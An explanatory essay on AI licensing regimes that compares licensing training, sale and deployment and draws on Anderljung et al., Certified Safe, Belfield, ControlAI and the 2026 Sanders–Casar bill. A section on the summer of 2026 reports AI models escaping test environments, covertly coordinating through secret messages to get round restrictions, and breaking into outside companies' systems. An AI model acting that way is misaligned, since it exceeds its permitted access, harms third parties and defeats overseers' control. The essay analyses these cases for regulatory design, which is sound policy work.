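# Licensing AI: whom to license, and whether to license training, sale or deployment

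## What an AI license is and what it can attach to

AI licensing is a proposed form of regulation under which a company would need a government's permission before building, selling or releasing certain AI systems. Most proposals concern frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Governments already regulate airliners, prescription drugs, banks and power stations this way. AI licensing has had prominent supporters since 2023, but they have often meant different things by it. Some would license the company, while others would license each model or the data center where the training happens. Some would require permission before training, and others only before release.

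A license is permission from an authority to do something that is unlawful without it, even for someone who is careful and harms nobody. The authority can refuse permission, attach conditions to it, or revoke it later. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) says that licensed companies in high-risk industries usually also have to report regularly to the government and follow rules that make the activity safer. *Certified Safe* (2024) uses a narrower term, "approval regulation", for schemes in which a firm cannot market a product, or sometimes even develop it, until a regulator approves it based on experiments that show it to be safe. All approval regulation is licensing, but many licenses involve no product test, such as a bank's license, which is based on judgments about the bank.

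A document's name doesn't reliably show whether it is a license. The U.S. Code (2016) defines "license" to include any agency permit, certificate, approval, registration, charter or "other form of permission". So the certificate that the Federal Aviation Administration issues for a new type of airliner is a license, and a "registration" would be one too if an official could refuse it.

### Tools that do not require permission

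Registration in the ordinary sense is a duty to tell the authority who is doing what, without having to wait for approval. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 worked roughly this way. It set reporting requirements for next-generation models and large computing clusters (Smith 2024, *Licensing Frontier AI Development*), but a company that had reported could carry on. Disclosure makes information available to outsiders as well. Since 1934, American securities law has required companies to publish financial figures in annual and quarterly reports, and an investor who dislikes the figures can sell the shares.

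Under voluntary certification, a developer that failed an industry body's safety assessment would lose its seal of approval but could still release its model. An audit produces a finding, such as an outside expert's statement that a model does or does not meet a safety standard, but the finding isn't binding unless another rule makes it so. Liability applies after harm has occurred. In the Senate hearing that brought AI licensing into American politics, Senator Lindsey Graham gave the example of a buyer suing the makers of a ladder that doesn't work.

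A suspension power, which lets an authority stop something that was lawful to start, is the power most similar to a license and is easily confused with it. Nobody needs a license to be a company director in the United States, but the Securities and Exchange Commission can, under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, bar a person from serving as one, an example from Anderljung and colleagues. The American government blocked released AI models in June 2026 without a licensing law.

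American drug law is the standard illustration of how much the timing matters, and *Certified Safe* retells the story. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill company tested a new liquid medicine for flavor, appearance and fragrance, then shipped 633 crates of it. The medicine contained a poison used as antifreeze. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent out nearly all of its inspectors and chemists to get it back, and more than 100 people died. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring firms to submit evidence of safety before they could sell a new drug. But a drug could still go on sale if the agency did not refuse it within 60 days, so an overworked office could let one through by doing nothing. Congress extended the period to 180 days in 1962. What an AI licensing bill provides for when the regulator misses its deadline matters for the same reason, because a license that can be granted by default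 is not far from a registration.

### The life of a model

Smith, a policy analyst at the RAND Corporation, divides frontier model development into three stages that a law could license: acquiring and setting up hardware, training, and deployment. A slightly finer division is useful.

First the developer needs thousands of chips in one large cluster. Some companies own their hardware, but many rent it through the cloud from Microsoft, Google or Amazon, so a second company is involved before any model exists.

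Next, the developer trains the model, which starts as a structure filled with random numbers and has no abilities. Training can take several months. The model processes enormous amounts of data, and the numbers, called weights, gradually change until it can write software or pass a bar exam. Developers often save a copy partway through, called a checkpoint, to check progress. When training ends, the weights amount to a single computer file. A thief who copies that file has, for practical purposes, what the developer paid for. In 2024, *Certified Safe* put that cost at over a hundred million dollars for the most capable models.

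Company staff then use the model internally, and paid testers probe it. This period is easy to overlook and can be long. Altman (2023) said in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* that OpenAI spent more than six months testing and improving GPT-4 before releasing it. A developer might never release a model and instead use it to produce inventions to sell.

Deployment makes the model available to people outside the company. Customers usually pay to send requests to the model over the internet, while the weights stay on machines run by the developer or a close partner. The developer can then watch for misuse and cut a customer off. When a developer publishes open weights instead, as Meta has with its Llama models, anyone can download, run and alter them. If a government later withdrew the license, it could punish the publisher but could not recall the copies.

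Finally, other firms build the model into products. By 2023 Morgan Stanley was using GPT-4 in a chatbot for its financial advisers, and Khan Academy was trying it as a tutor. The original developer does not expect some of these uses. A few weeks after OpenAI let ChatGPT connect to outside software, someone outside the company wrote Auto-GPT, a free program that let such systems access the internet and source code.

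### Training compute and compute thresholds

A licensing law has to specify which models it covers, and most proposals start from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. This equals the number of chips, times the operations each performs per second, times the length of the run in seconds. For example, 20,000 chips that each sustain 5 × 10^14 operations per second will perform 10^26 operations in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. Ten times as many chips would reach the same total in under twelve days, so a rule that counts operations is harder to evade than one that counts chips or days.

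A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. In a licensing law, it determines who must apply for a license, but the decision to grant one depends on other evidence. The threshold is convenient because developers can estimate training compute before training begins, when there is no model to test. But compute is only a proxy for a model's abilities, since better data or algorithms can produce the same abilities with less compute. Anderljung and colleagues propose it only as an initial way to identify models that might be dangerous. People disagree about where to set the threshold.

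The alternative is to base the law on what a model can do, such as help someone create a new biological agent. That is closer to the real concern, but it suits a license for deployment much better than a license for training, because a regulator can test a finished model for an ability but can only forecast what an untrained one will be able to do.

### Who holds the license, and when

A licensing scheme is defined by who or what needs a license and at what stage. Larkfield, a hypothetical developer, wants to train a model, L5, using three times the compute threshold. It will rent chips from a cloud company, Northgate, and an audit firm, Brandt, will check Larkfield's safety work. A drug company, Teller, wants to use L5, including a protein-design capability that Larkfield withholds from ordinary users.

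In the grid, "sale or access" covers which buyers may have chips, a model or a particular capability. "Deployment" covers whether anyone outside may have them at all. Each cell gives the act that would be unlawful without the license if the law required one.

| Who or what needs the license | Training | Sale or access | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Larkfield starts any run above the threshold | Larkfield sells a restricted capability to any customer | Larkfield offers any frontier model to the public |
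| Model | Larkfield starts the run for L5, whatever it has trained before | Larkfield gives Teller protein design, which L5's license does not cover | Larkfield releases L5, even if its predecessor had approval |
| Data center or cloud seller | Northgate runs the L5 job in its data center | Northgate rents out a cluster of this size | Northgate runs L5 for the public from its data center |
| Customer | Teller retrains L5 on its own data | Larkfield rents the cluster, or Teller obtains protein design | Teller sells hospitals a product with L5 inside |
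| Auditor | Brandt signs off the training plan | Brandt vouches for Teller as a safe buyer | Brandt signs the report that clears L5 for release |

A real law would fill only a few of these cells. Larkfield is responsible for a breach in both of the top two rows, because a model cannot break the law. A company license would cover L5 and its successors until the authority withdrew it, whereas Larkfield would need a new model license for each one. Larkfield also appears as a customer because it is one of Northgate's. The auditor's row does little on its own. Unless the law also forbids Larkfield to go ahead without a licensed auditor's signature, only Brandt is responsible for an unlicensed report.

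No cell covers internal use. After training, Larkfield's engineers can use L5 on the company's own code for months without selling or deploying it. A training license could cover this use if its conditions continued after the run ended, but a deployment license could do so only if the law defined "deployment" broadly enough to include use by a company's own staff. Anderljung and colleagues cite internal use as one reason for adding a development license, along with the risk that someone steals or leaks the model before release.

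Smith lays out several options for how many licenses one project should need. A regime could issue a single license before development starts and require the developer to keep meeting conditions throughout. It could also issue separate licenses. In his example, Microsoft would hold one for the data centers, and OpenAI would apply for a second to train a model in one of them and a third to deploy it. Or the law could require a license only for deployment but make that license depend on how the developer had trained the model, including how securely.

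This last design is the lightest, and it appeals because developers can start work without waiting. But it affects training only if the developer wants to deploy the model, so it doesn't constrain a company that plans to keep its model in-house. The later review also doesn't help if a rival state has already copied the weights from a badly secured cluster, which is the example Smith uses to argue for requirements at all three stages.

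### How the idea entered politics in 2023

On May 16, 2023, a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee heard three witnesses on rules for AI. Senator John Kennedy asked each for two or three reforms. According to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, began with "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and that could take the license away. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, wanted a safety review like the FDA's before any wide release. To get a license under his proposal, a developer would have to make a safety case, a structured argument with evidence, showing why the benefits outweighed the harms. In Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), Senator Lindsey Graham compares AI to nuclear power, where nobody can build a plant without permission. Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred to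 regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, though when Graham pressed her she allowed that some tools might need a license.

Senator Mazie Hirono said she could not picture a licensing scheme for something so vast. In a reply narrower than his main proposal, Altman told her that current models did not need a licensing agency and that he was thinking ahead to when AI nears artificial general intelligence, a loose term for systems that match people across most intellectual work. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked how a law should define its scope, Altman said a compute threshold would be easiest but that he would prefer one based on capabilities.

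Altman was also vaguer in his written testimony, where he suggested "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a capability threshold. Larkfield would need permission to start training if a license were required, but not if it only had to register.

The first prominent legislative outline is unclear in the same way. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley announced their framework on September 8, 2023, as Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023) reported. In the text from Senator Blumenthal's office, the heading refers to a "licensing regime" under an independent oversight body, but the sentence beneath it would require companies to "register" with that body. The requirement covers developers of sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and of models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition.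 The conditions are stricter than registration would need: risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting, with audits of companies "seeking licenses". *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework*, from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, reads it as a true license that companies would have to apply for and receive. That is probably the better reading, but the senators never specified which acts would be unlawful without the license. In September 2024, AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, still listed the framework as proposed. Altman's position had changed by the time he returned to the Senate two years after his first appearance. He joined other executives in urging a hands-off approach, as Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* notes.

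### Two ways for a license to go wrong

Any licensing authority can refuse safe work or approve dangerous work, and Smith sees both risks in AI. Loopholes, vague requirements or an incompetent agency would leave gaps in the protection, while overbroad rules could entrench a few powerful companies or needlessly halt progress. Refusing safe work can even make AI less safe, because heavy rules would also slow some research on making it reliable.

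Suppose a regulator tests 1,000 models, 20 of which are dangerous. Its tests catch 90 percent of the dangerous models and wrongly flag 10 percent of the safe ones. The regulator then refuses 18 dangerous models and 98 safe ones, and licenses the other 2 dangerous ones. A stricter pass mark might catch those 2 but would also refuse more safe models. Only better tests would reduce both kinds of error at once. These figures exclude dangerous models below the compute threshold, whose developers never had to apply for a license.

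Wrongly licensing a dangerous model is also easier to notice than wrongly rejecting a harmless one. If a licensed model causes a disaster, everybody learns of it, but nobody may ever find out that a rejected model was harmless. Frontier developers would also file far fewer than 1,000 applications, so a regulator would have few cases to learn from about how often it was wrong.

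## The case for licensing training

Supporters of licensing training argue that a deployment license comes too late. By the time a developer asks to release a model, the weights are already on a server where someone could steal them, and the developer's staff may have been using the model for months. If the developer needs permission to start the training run, the authority can require good security and careful procedures before the weights exist. Jason Matheny, the chief executive of RAND, made an early call for such licensing, which Anderljung and colleagues quote in their 2023 paper. He wanted a licensing regime to cover "the models that are being built" and the compute that goes into them, and to stop companies from sharing the most capable models freely around the world.

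### Harm before release

Far more people could use a stolen model than could build one. Anderljung and colleagues put the cost of creating the most advanced models in 2023 at tens of millions of dollars, while running a finished one costs vastly less. Criminals and foreign states have broken into comparably valuable digital property before, they note, and a model could be stolen before its release.

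One example used to argue for licensing training is the leak of LLaMA, a language model from Meta. Meta announced it in February 2023 and let researchers apply for the weights. Within a week, people had posted them on several websites, against Meta's terms. In March a group at Stanford used LLaMA and some sample answers from an OpenAI model to attempt a copy of ChatGPT for less than $600. The copy fell short of the original, and the group took it offline over cost and safety concerns, but the code and documentation for making another one stayed public.

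The LLaMA leak shows how fast a leak becomes permanent, though it isn't a case of theft before deployment, because Meta had already sent the weights outside the company. It also suggests that a license for wide deployment, the kind Anderljung and colleagues describe, might never have covered LLaMA, because Meta was giving the model only to researchers who had applied for it.

Security at the leading companies was poor. Belfield (2024) writes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no AI company had reached level three on RAND's five-level security scale by September 2024. At level three, a company can probably stop criminal gangs and its own disloyal employees. Stopping a foreign state requires the upper levels, and Belfield thinks companies would need help from their country's intelligence agencies to reach them.

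Supporters also stress that nobody can recall a published model. That alone is a reason to license deployment. But a thief or a disgruntled employee could also publish the model, and neither would apply for a license. The only way to prevent such a leak is to make sure the developer guards the weights from the first checkpoint onward, which is a reason to license training.

A developer needs to decide how well to guard a model before it knows whether the model is dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues report that overall performance tends to improve smoothly as developers add compute, but that particular abilities, such as modular arithmetic or answering questions in Farsi, have sometimes appeared suddenly. Other researchers dispute how real these jumps are. If they do happen, a developer could discover a dangerous ability in a model that it had been storing carelessly for weeks, and tightening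 security then would not recover a copy that had already been stolen.

### The development license of 2023

Anderljung and colleagues would first require a license for wide deployment, with a development license as a possible complement. The conditions for a development license would be fairly modest. Developers might have to protect their models from theft, keep a register of risks and safety incidents, and assess the risks before each new training run. Smaller developers could get public subsidies toward the cost. Overseeing development would also let the regulator learn about new models sooner and update the rules faster.

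This version of the license is mainly a check on how carefully a company works. A developer could meet all of its conditions while planning a very dangerous model. The developer would have to assess the risks, but it would not have to drop the project if the assessment found that they were high.

The paper concedes that permission to do research is required less often than permission to sell, but it gives two American precedents. Anyone testing an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate and must follow flight restrictions, because a test flight can kill people even without paying passengers on board. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, most people who possess, use or transfer certain dangerous germs and toxins must register with the government, follow handling rules and submit to inspections. They must also carry out security assessments meant to keep the material away from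 people who would misuse it.

The germ program is the closer comparison for the risk of theft. But it works from a list of agents that scientists already know to be dangerous. A model above a compute threshold might turn out to be harmless or the most dangerous yet, and the authority would have to decide how strict to be without knowing which.

Anderljung and colleagues write that licensing is warranted only for the highest-risk activities, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and other kinds of regulation look inadequate. They feared that licensing the models of 2023 would impose burdens disproportionate to the risk. They also wanted governments to invest first in safety standards and in tests to put them into practice, and to hire officials knowledgeable enough not to depend on the companies' expertise.

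### From notice to preapproval

Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, would introduce a training license in stages. At first, developers would only have to notify the government before a frontier training run. Later, as models become more capable, developers would also have to submit a risk assessment, perhaps as a safety case for the run, covering the abilities and risks they expect, their information security, and their plans for testing. Independent assessors would comment on the assessment, or outside auditors would carry it out themselves. In the final stage, developers would need the regulator's approval for the run, which it would give only if satisfied that the risks were low enough. Belfield compares this to the approval that regulators already require for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments.

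Only the final stage of the gradual approach is a license. Before that stage, Larkfield could file an alarming risk assessment for L5 and start training the next day, unless the law also gave someone the power to object. But the approach has the practical advantage that a regulator would read several years of notices and risk assessments before it had to refuse anyone a license, which is roughly the preparation that Anderljung and colleagues wanted.

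Belfield doesn't think preapproval would burden the companies much. Only a few of them can afford a frontier run, and they do one or two a year. Each run takes months and a large share of the company's computing power, so the company already plans carefully and checks the risks internally. Sharing that work with a government "would not represent a significant additional burden", he writes. This seems right for the paperwork but less so for the wait for approval, because leaving thousands of chips idle costs a company far more than writing a document.

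A training license also needs a way to catch people who don't apply. Releasing a model to the public is hard to do in secret, but a company could train one without telling anyone. Belfield's answer is to send auditors detailed but anonymized reports of how the largest data centers are using their chips. One technique, which he takes from earlier work, sends a cryptographic puzzle to chips chosen at random. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with a run that nobody has reported, and the auditor learns this without seeing what the chip is computing. The government would stop runs that broke the rules and could penalize the lab and the data center. (The case for licensing data centers in their own right comes later.)

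The case for licensing training assumes that the most capable models will keep needing enormous amounts of compute. Belfield estimates that training GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25 operations, 10,000 times as many as GPT-2, and thinks another 10,000-fold increase is possible by 2030. A training run of that size, 2 × 10^29 operations, would need tens of millions of chips and as much electricity as a city of a million people. Very few companies could attempt it, and a regulator could easily find them. Belfield accepts that his proposals would be much less compelling if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, let smaller groups catch up.

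### ControlAI's three licenses

ControlAI, a campaign group, is more worried about AI that escapes human control than about theft. Its paper *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes turning the AI safety institutes set up by Britain, the United States and other countries into independent regulators that would issue three kinds of license.

1. **Training license.** A developer needs one for any model above 10^25 operations. It has to present detailed plans for reducing risk, in line with the commitments that companies made at the Seoul AI summit in 2024, including a procedure for shutting down a system whose risks prove unacceptable.
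2. **Compute license.** Cloud companies and data centers need one if they operate above 10^17 operations per second. They have to keep track of their hardware and know who their customers are.
3. **Application license.** Companies that build on a licensed model need one too. Approval is automatic if they don't significantly increase what the model can do.

The thresholds are low. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, would have needed a training license under Belfield's figure. The 20,000-chip cluster from the earlier example would pass 10^25 operations in less than twelve days. ControlAI's compute threshold for facilities is even lower in practice, since 200 chips running at the speed in that example would reach it. Those chips would need more than three years to train a model that required a license. ControlAI presumably wants to cover small facilities so that a developer can't avoid scrutiny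 by dividing a training run among many of them.

The scheme also prohibits some things outright, even for models below the thresholds. Nobody may build an AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks, or one for which there is no safety case. A system must not be able to break out of its designated environment. AI systems should not improve or develop other AI systems. If a developer breaks one of these rules, the regulator can revoke its licenses, delete its systems and pursue criminal charges, and a safety board can order a model shut down.

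The prohibitions do much more than the training license does. Read literally, the last one would stop a developer from using a coding model to help write the software that trains its next model. The prohibitions are also hard to apply to a license application, because a regulator would have to predict whether L5 will surpass human intelligence before anyone has trained it. The safety-case rule partly avoids this problem by putting the burden of proof on Larkfield. L5 is unlawful if the company can't give a robust argument that the model won't use a dangerous ability, so the regulator doesn't have to prove that the danger is real.

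### A pause first, then permission

The most drastic American proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, begins with a halt. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced it on September 3, 2026. Sanders introduced it in the Senate as S. 5493 on September 23, and Casar introduced it in the House as H.R. 10538 the next day, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Both bills went to committee and are unlikely to pass.

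The Act would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and immediately pause work on "advanced" systems. The Standard reports that the House bill generally defines these as systems whose training took at least 10^25 operations, counting both integer and floating-point arithmetic so that a developer couldn't avoid the threshold by switching number formats. The secretary of a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust the figure every year. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that had not already been released. The pause would end once the department was fully staffed and had set safety rules.

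Accounts differ on what the Act would require after the pause. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department. According to *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (Tom's Guide), companies would need authorization to develop or distribute advanced models, and the models would need separate approval before deployment. An Associated Press report, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), mentions only the approval before deployment. These accounts are compatible if the Act licenses the company at the training stage and the model at the deployment stage. Larkfield would then need a charter before it trained L5 but might not need approval for L5 itself until release, which is a weaker check on any single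 training run than Belfield's preapproval.

The sponsors narrowed their definition of superintelligence before introducing the bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of September 3, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their announcement of the bill's introduction, in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, referred to AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. Only the first wording would cover a model that equaled people at many tasks without surpassing them. Both versions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the government.

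Besides granting permits, the department would monitor frontier systems at every stage for dangerous abilities, such as resisting shutdown commands, and supervise the removal of those abilities. Tom's Guide reports that the department could order a company to disable a system or disconnect it from the internet. Individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison, and others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. The bill's sponsors liken the prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could lose its authorization and forfeit assets and intellectual property. It could also face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as a forced dissolution.

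They also argue that the companies have already accepted the principle that unsafe development should stop. OpenAI and Meta both said in 2025 that they would stop development if their technology became too advanced to operate safely without new safeguards, and Anthropic made a similar promise in 2023, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. Under the Act, the companies would no longer decide when to stop. Some of their employees support the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who endorsed it because superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and "we shouldn't be playing such games".

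One weakness is that official inaction would prolong the pause, whereas inaction under the 1938 drug law had the opposite effect. A president who disliked the new department could leave its posts empty, and a Congress that disliked it could refuse to fund them. The freeze on modifying covered systems could also block safety repairs unless the final text exempts them, since developers often fix a safety flaw by training the model further.

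### What happened in the summer of 2026

Until recently, the argument that models can do harm before release rested mostly on the risk of theft. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI later acknowledged that the models had also gained access to four other public services, MeriTalk reports. Sanders's office says that more than 1,000 agents, copies of a model that carry out tasks on their own, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages while working together to get around the company's restrictions. It also says that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach.

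Like OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have lost control of tests. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models got onto the internet from the test environments of outside evaluators and broke into the real systems of three organizations. Meta acknowledged that one of its models had hacked another company after someone set up a test wrongly.

These attacks hit real companies, and the models did not need a public release to carry them out. But developers keep testing models after launch, so a model under test may already be public. Neither MeriTalk nor Sanders's office says whether the public could already use the models involved, at OpenAI or at the other two companies. That matters because a deployment license could set conditions on how a developer tests a released model, but it would not cover a model that had not yet reached the application stage.

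A training license that only authorized the start of a run would not have helped in July either, because the failure came afterwards, in the test environment. To help, the license's conditions would have to continue after training and require the developer to isolate the model, monitor it and report escapes. Security against theft isn't enough, since a server that keeps intruders out may still let an agent reach the internet. Anderljung and colleagues suggest conditions that are mostly about theft, although their register of safety incidents would at least have recorded the escape. ControlAI's ban on breaking out of a designated environment fits the case much better, and it would apply whether or not the developer had a training license.

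A legislature could also require containment without a license and fine companies that fail at it. A license adds an inspection beforehand and the threat of losing permission to train. The threat would probably influence a company more than a fine would. The inspection is less useful than it sounds, because OpenAI apparently believed that its agents were isolated, and an inspector who relied on the company's description would have believed it too. Someone would have to try to break out of the environment before the models did. Because Claude escaped from environments that outside evaluators ran, the license would also have to make Larkfield responsible for every place it sends L5, including Brandt's machines.

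### Judging a model that does not exist yet

When Larkfield applies for a license to train L5, the regulator cannot test the model because it does not exist yet. The regulator can inspect the servers, question the security staff and read the shutdown plan, but it has only a forecast of what L5 will be able to do, and it is unclear how far such forecasts can be trusted. The objection to licensing training is therefore that the regulator judges the applicant while claiming to judge the model, so a company with excellent procedures could get permission to build a dangerous model.

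This objection isn't very serious if the worry is theft or escape, because a regulator can check locks and test environments in advance, just as it can inspect a laboratory before any pathogens arrive. The objection is stronger against those who want the license to prevent dangerous models from being created, as ControlAI and the sponsors of the Act do.

Supporters of licensing can reply that a license need not cover the whole training run. Developers already save checkpoints, and Belfield wants independent evaluations throughout training. A law could make permission to continue depend on the results. Larkfield's run for L5 would need 3 × 10^26 operations. If the threshold were 10^26, the first license might cover the run up to that point, when the regulator would test the checkpoint and decide whether to renew the license. It would do the same at 2 × 10^26.

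Whether this is practical depends on how quickly the regulator can review the model. On the cluster of 20,000 chips, the run takes about 347 days, and two-week stops at the two checkpoints add 8 percent. With ten times as many chips, the run takes 35 days, and the same stops add 80 percent. Larkfield could instead keep training while the regulator tests a saved copy. But in two weeks the larger cluster performs about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, so L5 would have passed the second checkpoint before the results from the first came back. Unless reviews took only a few days, the regulator would always be testing an outdated version of the model.

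Tests on a half-trained model can also miss dangerous abilities. Anderljung and colleagues list several inexpensive ways to improve a model after training, including further training on specialized data, asking it to reason step by step, and giving it tools such as a search engine. A checkpoint that does poorly on a test of biological knowledge might do well with those aids. If abilities do appear suddenly, one could also emerge between the last checkpoint and the end of the run. A reassuring result is therefore only weak evidence about the finished L5. An alarming result is more useful, because the regulator could refuse to renew the license based on something the model had done, while Larkfield probably still held the only copies.

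## The case for licensing deployment

A regulator can learn much more once training has ended. It can test the model that the public would get, for example by asking L5 to help design a virus, or by checking how often a clever prompt gets around its refusals. These tests have limits, but they produce evidence about L5 itself. Supporters of a deployment license would therefore let Larkfield train the model but require the company to get permission before letting outsiders use it.

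Release is also when most people are first exposed to a model. Before that, only Larkfield's staff and some paid testers, all known to Larkfield, can use L5. Afterwards millions of strangers can, and a few will want to do harm. Some problems appear only at that scale, because strangers try things no tester thought of. A deployment license does little about thefts and escapes during development, so people who worry mainly about those want a training license too.

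The other attraction of licensing deployment is that research would not need a license. A university group or a company could train any model it liked and would need a license only to offer it to others. Many experimental models never become products, so nobody would have to file or review applications for them.

### Permission or damages

Law professors Malgieri and Pasquale (2023) argue in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* that companies should need permission to deploy such systems, even though having to pay for the harm they cause already gives them a reason to be careful. They say that some wrongs are too serious for money to put right, that lawsuits can take years while the damage spreads, and that companies treat small fines as a cost of doing business.

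Economists have a more precise version of this argument. Steven Shavell showed in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that liability gives a company too little reason to be careful if it couldn't pay for all the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit. Suppose L5 has a 1 percent chance of causing a trillion dollars of damage, and Larkfield is worth $100 billion. The expected damage is $10 billion, but Larkfield can't lose more than it has, so its expected loss is only $1 billion. If a safeguard costing $3 billion would remove the risk, buying it would benefit society but lose Larkfield money. Higher damages wouldn't help, because the company would already be bankrupt. A licensing authority could refuse to let Larkfield deploy L5 until the safeguard was in place.

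Shavell's analysis also finds that liability works better than regulation when the company understands the risks and the regulator doesn't. This counts against licensing, because AI companies know far more about their models than any government does. *Certified Safe* replies that approval narrows this gap, since a developer that wants a quick decision has to hand over convincing evidence. But the regulator would still need people who can judge that evidence.

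It is also harder to stop a service once people depend on it. In early 2023 Italy's data protection authority acted against Replika, a companion chatbot, and then against ChatGPT. Malgieri and Pasquale think that both bans were justified, but they report that many users suffered emotional distress, so people would have suffered whether or not the authority acted. They argue that the authority would have avoided this dilemma if the companies had needed to justify their products before releasing them. Their argument is more persuasive for Replika, which people used as a friend, than for ChatGPT. A license doesn't remove the problem, because an authority may discover a danger years after approving a product, when even more people rely on it.

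### An approval process, stage by stage

*Certified Safe* has the most detailed design for approving a model. It borrows mainly from how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft, and gives the job to a hypothetical Federal AI Administration within the Department of Energy. Developers would need permission both to train and to release models above 10^26 operations, though *Certified Safe* suggests that a government could begin with approval before release and add the training stage when models become more attractive to thieves.

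At the ideation stage, Larkfield reports how much compute it plans to use for L5. The agency can make an exception to the threshold to include a smaller model with an unusual design. Larkfield and the agency also talk informally about which features Larkfield could show to be safe, so that it doesn't build something that can't pass.

Before training L5, Larkfield applies for a training authorization. It must describe the model's design, data and intended users, set out a timetable, and forecast how well the model will do at successive checkpoints. It must also explain its safety measures and the security of every site that will hold the weights. A board of senior agency officials and independent machine learning experts checks the application and decides. Larkfield has a reason to forecast accurately, because if it predicts too much ability it must pay for security it doesn't need, and if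 it predicts too little the board may pause the run.

During training, the agency compares each checkpoint with the forecast. The board might halt the run if, say, L5 already matched the best existing models a third of the way through and was still improving quickly. Meanwhile, the agency and Larkfield prepare the examination that L5 will take at the end. The agency is mainly responsible for the certification basis, which lists the requirements L5 must meet before release. Larkfield is mainly responsible for planning experiments to show that L5 meets each one.

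Aviation shows how exact such a list can be. Under American rules, an airliner's emergency lights must work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. An unusual design also gets its own special conditions, and the Airbus A380 had 32. If L5 learned to browse the internet by itself, the agency might add a condition that it obey the files that mark parts of a website as off limits to automated visitors.

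**Showing compliance.** Larkfield runs the experiments and argues that the results meet every requirement. The agency gets full access to the model, including its weights, and repeats a sample of the experiments, preferably without telling Larkfield which ones. It may also run its own private tests. Then the board decides. If L5 falls short on any requirement, Larkfield can offer more evidence, change the model or ask for a narrower release. Changing the model means repeating a large share of the tests, so Larkfield would often prefer to narrow the release, perhaps by offering L5 to hospitals but not to the public.

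An approved developer receives instructions for keeping the model safe and a deployment card that lists the permitted uses and conditions. Any other deployment is unlawful. The license needs no regular renewal, but after deployment Larkfield and the agency must keep retesting L5 with the newest techniques, and Larkfield must report incidents and near misses. Inspectors visit, and the agency can fine the company or suspend or revoke its certification.

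The hardest document to write is the certification basis. *Certified Safe* classes it as a "deep" challenge, meaning that approval can't succeed without much more work on it. The paper gives the same grade to finding experiments that prove each requirement is met. Because the agency finishes this list of requirements at about the time training ends, Larkfield would spend most of its money before it knew exactly what L5 had to pass. The early talks reduce this risk, but they also give officials and the company a shared interest in a list that L5 can satisfy.

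### Where the analogies hold and where they fail

Aircraft certification is a better comparison for the process of licensing AI models than drug approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which politicians usually mention. A few large companies spend years and enormous sums on one aircraft design, build a prototype that engineers can test, and sell the aircraft only after the FAA has certified the design. A drug company must ask the FDA before it even begins human trials, then run them in phases, often planning each one from the results of the last. FDA experts then take six to ten months to review the full application. At that pace, an AI developer's model would be obsolete by the time the developer got an answer, so *Certified Safe* proposes that the agency plan the tests during training.

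*Certified Safe* also points to aviation's safety record, which as of 2024 was two deaths on American commercial flights since 2010. In January 2025 a passenger jet and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people, though the jet's certification was not the problem. The Boeing 737 MAX is worse for the analogy, because the FAA certified it and two of them crashed abroad in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion over a charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA.

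In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell say they think simply copying drug approval would suit frontier AI badly. One reason is that the product is hard to define. A drug is a particular compound for a particular condition, but L5 changes whenever Larkfield retrains it or connects it to new tools. Several companies may also share the work, with one training a model, another adapting it and a third selling the result. The risks can also spread beyond the user. A bad drug mostly hurts the people who take it, but someone could use L5 to hurt people who have never used it.

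Their most serious objection is that nobody knows all the possible harms, let alone how likely they are. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular reaction, we can be 95 percent confident that fewer than one in 1,000 later patients will have it, provided they resemble the patients in the trial. If L5 refuses 3,000 dangerous requests, the regulator learns very little from the same calculation, because a determined attacker will keep looking for a request that works.

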